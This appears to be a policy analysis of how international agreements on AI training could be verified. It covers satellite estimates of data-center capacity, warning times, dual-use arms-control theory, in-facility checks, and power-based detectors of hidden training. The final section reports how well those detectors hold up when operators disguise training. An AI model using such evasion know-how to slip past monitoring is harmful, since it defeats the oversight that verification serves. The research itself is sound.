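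| Facility power (IT power × 1.4) | 280 MW | 335 MW | The ratio, which might be 1.2 rather than 1.4 |
| Chips | 92,000 | 110,000 | The power each chip needs, and how full the building is |
| H100-equivalents | 232,000 | 278,000 | The speed of each chip |

The estimate from the chillers is about one-sixth too low, which is good for a count made from space. Some of the difference may be real, since workers could have added chillers in the intervening six weeks. If the 200-megawatt estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range is 143 to 280 megawatts, or about 166,000 to 325,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity.

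That range still assumes that the observer knows which chip the data center uses. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 needed 139 megawatts of IT power. An observer who thought Colossus 2 also used H100s would have calculated about 144,000 H100-equivalents from its chillers, roughly half the true number. Epoch AI did not have to guess the chip type, because Musk had posted about the chips before the filing appeared. The agreement between the two columns is therefore better evidence for the power estimate than for the ability to identify chips from images.

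The method still worked as the site grew. In June 2026, estimates of the site's IT power were about 946 megawatts from the filing, about 850 from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the gas turbines. By late November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

### Mistakes in the estimates

Epoch AI publishes its corrections, which show the kinds of mistakes this method can produce. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They realized this was too much for a building of that size and later identified the equipment correctly.

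Another mistake was about when power would become available. Epoch AI had estimated that the Abilene site would have 600 megawatts by April 1, 2026. Three weeks after that date, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 megawatts were operational. Epoch AI then moved its date for 600 megawatts to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The mistake occurred even though Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world. Epoch AI had six separate sources on its power capacity, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

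Epoch AI misjudged the purpose of some buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, counting five ordinary data centers and a large tent as AI facilities until an industry expert familiar with the project corrected it. After the correction, its estimate of the site's eventual capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

An estimate of computing capacity can also change a great deal when analysts reconsider which chips a site holds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on November 6, 2026, the estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, in eastern China, fell 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and now assumed a mixture of three types of Huawei chip and Nvidia's H20. The new estimate had over 70 percent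 more chips, but they were less powerful on average.

### Builders' claims compared with photographs

The Federation of American Scientists study compared satellite images with company announcements at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a data center company, announced in October 2024 that it had begun building a 100-megawatt facility there, with 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. An image from the day before the announcement showed the site's perimeter and disturbed ground, so construction had begun, as Khazna said. Images from May 2024 already showed fenced construction yards, but nothing about the yards indicated a data center.

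In April 2025 Khazna said the building's steel structures were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in late August. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the photographs also made the company's original promise to start operations in the third quarter of 2025 look unrealistic. Khazna later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

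In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image from Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. 3DTested is a weak source, but Epoch AI's own timeline also puts the site far below a gigawatt that month.

xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, but photographs showed 35 on the site by April 2025, which the company had not announced. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs of the 35 turbines were taken from an airplane on a flight commissioned for the purpose, but Krawec argues that satellite images could also have shown the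 extra turbines.

Monitoring an agreement might work much like this. A document limited the number of visible objects, and anyone with a photograph could count them. But even turbines are not always easy to count. Campaigners who sued xAI in April 2026 over the turbines that power Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a market data company, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have been adding turbines throughout, so all three numbers could have been right at the time.

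The study's estimate of Colossus 1's total power was much less precise. It used Epoch AI's method to estimate a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment. That range includes the published figure of 300, but it is wide enough to include many other figures too. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a more helpful figure when it said it would use all of the site's computing capacity, which it put at more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 megawatts of IT power.

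In most of these cases the company had reason to appear bigger or further ahead than it was, but a government evading an agreement would want to appear smaller. It might put cooling equipment under a roof or choose a design that shows little of it. The ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment from satellites. Nobody appears to have tested Epoch AI's method on a data center whose builder was trying to deceive observers.

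### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they said that images do not readily show how many chips a data center holds, what type they are, or how much power they consume.

According to the study, satellite images cannot show chips, but they are still valuable for verifying visible equipment and construction progress, and for making broad estimates of capacity. Photographs taken before the roof goes on might also show how the builder plans to arrange the racks, which could help with estimating the number of chips.

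Heim and Pilz were right about chip type, as the revision at Wuhu shows. Their point about the number of chips also holds, because a finished hall may be partly empty. In its projection for Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, based on a reported figure for the surrounding area. The objection about power is now weaker, because analysts can often estimate how much power a site can draw, though not how much it draws at a given moment. Epoch AI's general figure for average use at data centers is 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

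How much these gaps matter depends on what an agreement limits. If it capped facility power at 300 megawatts, an observer could be confident that a site estimated to use 1,000 megawatts was over the limit, even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4. Observers could be similarly confident that the largest Soviet radars exceeded the ABM Treaty's limit. Estimates would be disputable only for sites near the limit, and negotiators could allow a margin for error there.

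A cap on computing capacity would be harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips in Colossus 2's first cluster, the same power would support almost 200,000 H100-equivalents. Outside observers would need information about the supply of chips to choose between these figures, and the conversion from power to computing capacity would change as newer chips do more per megawatt.

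### How many sites the public data cover

Epoch AI's data set has grown quickly since November 2025, when it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Those sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives figures of 86 sites and 44 percent of capacity for September 2026. By late November 2026, the data set covered 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts and a facility power of 20.4 gigawatts. The latest estimate of coverage is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

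Most of the sites are still in the United States. Texas alone has 15, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The sites abroad include DayOne's data centers in Malaysia and several in China, among them the two Huawei sites and Alibaba's at Zhangbei. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the data set usually includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. With some exceptions, the data set also leaves out facilities that opened before 2024. A site can therefore be missing because it is too small or too old, as well as because nobody has noticed it.

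An intelligence agency could presumably cover more, since it has better satellites and non-public sources. But Epoch AI's results depend heavily on documents as well as images. American builders usually need air-quality permits for their generators, and the applications may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI also first learns about many sites from news reports and company announcements. Other countries publish less, so error rates from a mostly American data set may be too low for the places a verifier would most want to watch.

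## How much warning does the construction of a data center give?

Observers could be slow to find a Soviet radar and still have years before it was ready to use. Data centers give less warning. Companies have built most of the largest AI sites in one and a half to three years, but xAI equipped an empty factory building in Memphis in about four months. Training a model then takes a few more months. The sooner other governments recognize what the builder is doing, the more of that time they can use.

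### Build times at the largest sites

Published figures for a typical build differ partly because they use different starting points. The Federation of American Scientists study gives 18 to 30 months from "concept to commissioning", which includes planning that no satellite could see. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a story on a report by the data company Sightline Climate, cites typical build times of 12 to 18 months. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts from the purchase of the land and reports that a project can take more than four years (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026).

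A verifier's warning begins with the first work visible on the ground. Epoch AI dates construction from the start of land clearing or building work, based on satellite images or local permits. To date first operation, it uses documents or images of a finished building with its power and cooling in place. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Most of the dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and its companion pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Oladimeji (2026) reported Microsoft's confirmation of the Wisconsin opening.

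| Site | First visible work | First part operating | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | By June 2026 | Up to 35 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months |
| Madison, Mississippi (Amazon) | October 2023 | June 2025 | 21 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
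| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 months |

A whole campus takes longer to build than its first buildings. At Abilene, Oracle said in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to its customer. Epoch AI estimated that the last two would be operational by November 1, 29 months after land clearing began. New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, about 25 months after clearing, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI's power estimates suggest that xAI's Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt faster, in 13 to 16 months, although xAI had projected 12.

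The choice of starting date can more than halve the reported build time. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI dates land clearing there to February 2024 and reports seven buildings operating 16 months later. Both accounts could be roughly right if the shorter one leaves out the groundwork. The longer period is the relevant one for warning only if an observer can tell from cleared land what the owner intends to build.

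The short construction time at Colossus 1 needs more checking because it began as a company's boast. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, announced that it and xAI had built the facility in 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI's timeline starts on April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux building. It lists the equivalent of 25,000 H100s as running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after the start. The claim therefore seems accurate to within about ten days, although Epoch AI's timeline also draws on company statements. xAI had reportedly expected to wait much longer because others had told it that the project would take two years.

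Much of the time saved came from starting with an existing building. Colossus 1 may have been unusually quick, but other developers are also reusing factories. One Stargate site is a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that already has a substation. Epoch AI expects the data center there to be no more than 300 megawatts.

### What sets the pace

Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a new grid connection now takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. In northern Virginia, the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. Some builders therefore generate their own power on site, but gas turbines are also scarce. A buyer may wait seven years for a combined-cycle turbine, the efficient kind that utilities use. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, instead bought smaller turbines derived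 from aircraft engines. Other builders did too, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* gives delivery dates of 2028 to 2030 for units ordered in 2025.

Transformers are another bottleneck. Manufacturers cannot deliver the largest ones without a small insulated fitting called a bushing, for which they quote waits of three to five years. Electricians and pipe fitters are also in short supply.

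Permits can take days or years. Texas approved a 360-megawatt gas plant for the Abilene site six days after Crusoe applied. In New Mexico, Oracle's Project Jupiter campus needs a new gas pipeline. The state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the federal energy regulator then opened a full review. Oracle has told investors that it will deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. Local opposition has slowed many other projects. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers had delayed or cancelled (Fortune, 2026).

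Chips are the last thing installed in a data center, and they go in quickly. The first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips reached Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to get about 50,000 of the chips running in the first building.

A government that had decided to break an agreement could avoid some of these delays. It could waive its own permits, move its project to the front of the queue for grid power, and ignore local opposition. It could not produce turbines or transformers by decree, but it could take them from other projects or buy them in advance. Large American companies already order such equipment well before they start putting up buildings, for ordinary commercial reasons. A long wait for equipment therefore adds little to the warning from satellites, because the wait can end before anyone clears the land. During that wait, intelligence about transformer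 orders might be more useful than satellite photographs.

All the sites in the table are American, and builders elsewhere may be faster. Prefabricated data centers arrive as large finished modules and need less skilled labor on site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe them as new to American AI companies but long familiar in China.

Prefabrication does not remove every delay. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the first 50 megawatts of a data center in New Jersey in four months. It put up the outer structure very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than planned. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. An observer who judged progress by the walls would have expected the site to open sooner than it did, as happened with the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

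### What satellites showed about delays in 2026

In April 2026 the Financial Times, relying on SynMax, a company that tracks construction with satellite images, reported that about 40 percent of American data center projects due that year were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. Tom's Hardware describes two of the sites, both in Texas and both for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, ten buildings totaling 1.4 gigawatts were due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with construction visibly started on only one. SynMax thought that one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. At the other site, in Milam County, a single building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said that the work was on schedule.

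Epoch AI later used completion dates from Texas building records to estimate that the last buildings in Shackelford County would begin operating in October and November 2028. This estimate fits SynMax's view of the site better than the original deadline does.

SynMax's forecasts cover the whole period from land clearing to operation. According to SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, the company uses observation alone, without permits or interviews, which is closer to a foreign intelligence agency's position than Epoch AI's method is. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the published findings as cross-checked against both. For four buildings at different stages, SynMax's median estimates imply between 15 and 21 months from clearing to operation. These were forecasts by a vendor advertising its product. Three of the buildings had a planned opening date of June 30, 2026, but SynMax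 expected none of the four to open before the end of December.

Analysts disagree about how widespread the delays are. Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed a related claim, based on Sightline Climate's data, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. They argued that such counts include speculative projects whose developers have announced a date without ordering equipment or securing power. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the largest cloud companies had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing data set, so it has an interest in the dispute, but a project can indeed miss its announced date without taking unusually long to build. A verifier could ignore the announced date and measure construction progress instead.

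Even then, the estimated dates are rough. Epoch AI had followed the Abilene site for a long time when it moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November 2026. It also estimated that the third and fourth buildings were operating by late May, while Cleanview, citing a press release from Crusoe, reported that they were still offline in June. Errors of this size are tolerable for a project that takes two years, but they could exceed the entire warning from one that takes four months.

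### Warning time in three cases

If an agreement forbids training a model, its parties can calculate warning time as follows:

warning time = construction time + length of the training run − time to detect and judge the violation

Construction time starts with the first visible work. The last term is the time needed to find the site, work out its purpose and decide that it breaks the agreement. The three illustrations below assume a three-month training run and six months to detect and judge the site. The six months is a guess, and an optimistic one compared with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was detected nearly four years after the decision to build it.

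| Illustration | Construction | Training | Detection and judgment | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a new campus | 24 months | 3 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| B: an existing building, refitted | 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| C: a lawful cluster turned to forbidden training | 0 months | 3 months | 6 months | None |

In illustration A, other governments would reach their judgment early in construction. But the 21-month figure applies only if the developer waits for the whole campus. The first building at Abilene had about 127,000 H100-equivalents after 16 months, more than the cluster that trained Grok 4. For a forbidden run of that size, the warning would be 16 + 3 − 6 = 13 months.

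The warning would be shorter still if observers could not identify the site until the cooling equipment appeared. At Abilene, the chillers for the first building were in place about 13 months after clearing began. An observer who waited for them and then reached a judgment immediately would have 16 + 3 − 13 = 6 months. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, so early recognition would probably require some other clue, such as an order for equipment or a new power line.

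In Illustration B, the amount of warning depends heavily on how quickly an intelligence agency reaches a conclusion. The developer goes from first work to finished model in seven months. An agency that needs seven months gives no warning, and one that needs three months would finish before training began. A refit also starts with less to see, because the building is already there. The first sign at Colossus 1 was a road. Turbines and cooling units have to go outside, but they may arrive only a few weeks before the chips.

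In illustration C, the calculated warning time is minus three months, meaning the developer would have finished the model three months before anyone judged the run a violation. The violation requires no change to the building, so warning would have to come from monitors inside the data center, which might shorten detection from months to days.

By the same method, a large radar that took five years to build would have given 60 − 6 = 54 months of warning, since a radar has no training stage. Even if detection had taken as long as it did at Krasnoyarsk, more than a year would have remained. A nationwide defense also required much more than one radar, while a forbidden training run may require only one cluster.

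The amount of warning a government needs depends on what it can do in that time. The United States, for example, already had decoys that could overcome a Soviet defense. In illustration A, a rival that recognized the violation in month 6 and began building its own campus that day would finish its model in month 33, six months after the violator. A rival that already had a suitable cluster could finish in month 9, long before the violator had completed its campus. The same 21 months of warning would be much more useful to a country with large data centers already running than to one without them.

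### Stopping a run, and copying a finished model

Before training starts, enforcement could work much as it did with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States asked the Soviet Union to dismantle. Workers can stop building, remove the equipment and tear down the data center's halls. Anyone who wanted to try again would then have to repeat most of the construction.

Demolishing a data center achieves much less once a model has been trained there. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy anywhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Destroying the data center would prevent the next training run there but would not recover the model, and an inspector could not confirm that the owner had deleted every copy. Late discovery is therefore much worse than it was with radars, since the Soviet Union could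 not keep using a radar after demolishing it.

Restrictions on chips could still limit how widely the owner used a very capable model, because running it for many users, or as many simultaneous copies, takes a large number of chips. The restrictions would not help much if the danger came from a few copies, or if the owner had other data centers that the agreement allowed.

One partly persuasive reply is that governments could discover a violation after training starts and still stop the run. An operator can halt a cluster in moments, whereas dismantling a radar takes months, and a barely trained model is of little use. If observers recognized a refit in month 5, one month into a three-month run, stopping the run then would prevent most of the training.

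In illustration B, however, they recognize it in month 6, when the developer has already done two-thirds of the computation. The whole run would take only 1.5 times that much. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, the computation used in frontier training runs increases by that factor in roughly three months. The interrupted model might be weaker than this comparison suggests, because developers often leave important steps until the end, but it could still be valuable. Developers also save copies of the model during training to recover from equipment failures. Unless inspectors secured those copies, the developer could resume the run on another cluster.

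Short of an attack or sabotage, only the government on whose territory the data center stands can stop a training run, and that government may have ordered the violation. Gorbachev halted work at Krasnoyarsk more than four years after the Americans found the radar. An agreement that relied on interrupting training would need a much faster procedure, because the run would be over before a three-month dispute was settled. The parties would have to agree in advance what evidence would oblige a government to halt a run.

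## Can an observer tell forbidden training from ordinary commercial computing?

An observer can find a large data center and estimate its capacity without learning what the operator is doing with it. The dispute over the radar near Krasnoyarsk lasted for years because the building seemed to fit several purposes, some legal and some not. Data centers are even harder to judge, because an operator can switch a cluster from permitted to forbidden work without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Checks inside the building could show much more, but they would risk exposing the owner's most valuable secrets to a foreign government.

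### Why the building does not reveal its use

Training and inference share much of their computation. Both run data through the model, but training also updates the parameters, and chips training a model together have to exchange results before each update. The same chips can do either job, so an operator switches between them by loading different software. A cluster that trained a chatbot last month could serve customers this month and analyze reconnaissance photographs for an army next month.

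The ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars relied on a radar's location and the direction its antenna faced, which together showed what part of the sky it covered. A data center has no orientation, and its location reveals little about its purpose because it can serve distant customers by cable. Analysts also learned about the Krasnoyarsk radar by comparing it with radars of known function, but a company can use the same data center design for either training or inference.

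An observer also learns little from how much electricity a site uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, so a load of that size does not even identify a building as an AI facility. The traffic between chips during training would be more distinctive, but it stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders cannot see it.

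A treaty could require designs that make a data center's function easier to recognize. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a cluster into groups of chips, 128 in one example, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. This resembles the suggestion that space-tracking radars should be physically able to look only upward. But the connections are cables and switches inside the building, so inspectors would have to confirm them. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the rule.

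### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Most weapons technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both military and civilian applications. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked in 2023 why states have managed to limit some of them and not others. They explain the difference partly by two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell an object's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the object's physical features, whether both uses follow the same path of development, where and how owners deploy the object, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect a violation.

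Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many applications and additional units are cheap. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the inspected state, because inspectors who come to look at one thing can learn about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Several changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

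| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. The technology itself creates few obstacles to an agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements may need intrusive inspections, but states can often tolerate them. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology since 1970. States have reached almost no agreements. |

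The one agreement in the last category, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

A technology can become easier to control, as rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for its space program. The United States wanted extensive inspections to tell the two uses apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets were easier to distinguish, because missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute more to the change in the rockets than to better satellites.

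By contrast, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without a treaty.

The categories are coarse, and some contain very few cases. The study counts strategic air defense, the category closest to the ABM Treaty's subject, as one where military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits this poorly, because the Soviets gave a partly civilian explanation that the Americans could not disprove from photographs. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the scores themselves from case histories, though they used published criteria. They claim only that technology has an independent effect, alongside politics and the balance of power.

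### Where AI clusters fall on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They think military systems will look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code, and that both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. This is a prediction from their theory. AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons.

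A large cluster deserves a separate score from AI in general, because a verifier would watch the cluster. An agreement on training also has to distinguish training from running finished models. A private company's training run could break the rules even with no military involvement, while a military office might lawfully run a finished model all day.

The largest sites are easy to recognize as AI data centers, but forbidden training is hard to tell from permitted computing because both use the same equipment in the same places. An owner can also switch from one to the other exceptionally quickly. The two kinds of rocket became distinguishable because their owners had to build different things for different jobs, which a cluster's owner doesn't have to do.

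Integration is harder to score. Clusters of this size resemble nuclear plants in that few organizations own them, each costs billions of dollars, and an inspector walking through one would see no tanks or aircraft. But a cluster may also process the work of thousands of businesses, hold a company's most valuable models and do jobs for the military. Integration is therefore probably high, which puts clusters in the category where agreements have nearly always failed.

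The exposure comes mainly from the information on the chips, though, so a technical remedy may be possible. If inspectors could learn whether a training run was permitted without learning much else, a cluster would be more like a nuclear plant, which states do allow foreigners to inspect. An American official described the same problem with nuclear plants in 1967, arguing that governments could often locate a plant without the owner's help but could seldom find out what went on inside without inspecting it.

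Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states might do better to regulate behavior than capabilities. They concede that under such rules a state can respond only after the damage is done. A late response may be acceptable for some military uses of AI, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

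Vaynman and Andrew Coe had already argued in 2019 that arms control faces a trade-off between transparency and security. One government needs enough access to be confident that the other is complying, but the same access could reveal weaknesses in the other's defenses that an enemy could exploit. If the first government needs more access than the second can safely give, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

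The ABM Treaty largely avoided this problem. A satellite could show the size, location and direction of a radar without revealing much about its electronics. Observing data centers from above also reveals little about the equipment inside, but it does not show what the computers are used for.

Baker and colleagues, who cite Coe and Vaynman on the danger of leaks, distinguish between declaring where clusters are and declaring what they do. A list of sites is less sensitive. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of use would include the models, the training methods and the data. A rival that copied a model could start using it at once, which is not true of most secrets an arms inspector might learn. Baker and colleagues therefore want verification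 equipment to examine this information in a sealed environment and release only the result.

### Checks inside a declared facility

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could immediately send inspectors to count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This would expose little about a site beyond its layout and number of chips, but it would not show what the chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues also propose inspections, but think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity before they could detect forbidden training.

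Many later proposals for checking how chips are used draw on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory. The developer keeps records of every training run that are detailed enough to prove how it produced its parameters. Governments also track the supply of chips so that nobody can assemble a large number of unmonitored ones. An inspector who retrieves a saved copy can check it against the developer's records, and a copy that fits no declared run is a sign of a violation.

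A verifier can test the developer's record by repeating parts of the computation it describes. If the record includes the model's parameters at regular intervals, the verifier can pick a stretch at random, load the parameters from its beginning, and run the declared code on the declared data. The result should approximately match the parameters recorded at the end of the stretch. Testing a few stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but the verifier needs the developer's model, code and data. A forged record might pass, so Baker and colleagues propose additional tests to catch forgeries.

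Baker and colleagues would do the re-running in a "trusted cluster" that both sides help secure. The verifier supplies and protects the chips so it can trust the results. The inspected party controls the room around them, which might have metal shielding to block radio signals, and lets out only a little information, such as a pass or a fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing that both sides trust "a tall order".

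The six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme are meant to be largely independent, so that if one fails, the others can still catch a violation. The table summarizes what each could contribute.

| Layer | What it could show | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Models and data, if the security fails | Basic versions exist, but are probably not strong enough |
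| Network taps between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | The exchanged data, unless a sealed device analyzes it | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running of samples | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | Little from the sensors; models, code and data from re-running, unless a trusted cluster protects them | Early tests of sensors; no complete system |
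| Whistleblower programs | Whatever employees know and choose to report | Unrelated secrets, unless the rules keep reports narrow | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with employees | Inconsistencies in their accounts | Unrelated secrets, unless both sides agree on the questions | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any part of a violation | Whatever the agency manages to obtain | In use already, with uncertain effectiveness |

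Security features in the chips offer the fullest view. Secure boot, an existing feature, is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software, which could then sign a record of each job. Confidential Computing, also an existing feature, lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted information without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

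In an international agreement, however, these features would have to withstand a government with physical control of the chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

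*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, rates confirming that a model ran in a protected part of a chip as possible in the near term. It says that signed certificates for every output and cryptographic proofs that a stated computation produced a given result still need research.

Published sources disagree on how soon separate devices could distinguish forbidden training from ordinary commercial computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about network taps, because a tap that recorded everything the chips sent each other would require changes to specialized networking hardware, and taps placed further away would miss part of the traffic.

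Sensors and re-running work as a pair. Re-running shows that declared work really happened, and sensors help to show whether anything else did. The verifier then calculates:

unexplained computing = computing the chips appear to have done − computing the declared work required

Small errors in this calculation matter at a large site. If a verifier can account for the activity of a cluster of 100,000 H100s only to within 10 percent, the margin of error is equivalent to 10,000 chips. At half their peak speed for a year, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly a third of what it took to train Grok 4. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. A smaller margin of error might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors.

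The verification layers that rely on people avoid most of these engineering problems. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, any of whom might have noticed something wrong. But a government could limit a secret run to a small, carefully watched team, and Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research will reduce the number of potential witnesses.

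### Recognizing training from electricity use

In 2026, researchers tested several ways of telling training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.

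In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also attached a probe to an H200, but gave the detector examples only of permitted work, none of training, and had it flag anything different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured power where electricity enters a data center, but only in simulation.

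| Study | Ordinary conditions | Operator disguises the training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of cases classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second periods of training flagged | At least 99.9% for five types of disguise |
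| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% detected within a day, against the strongest disguise they found |

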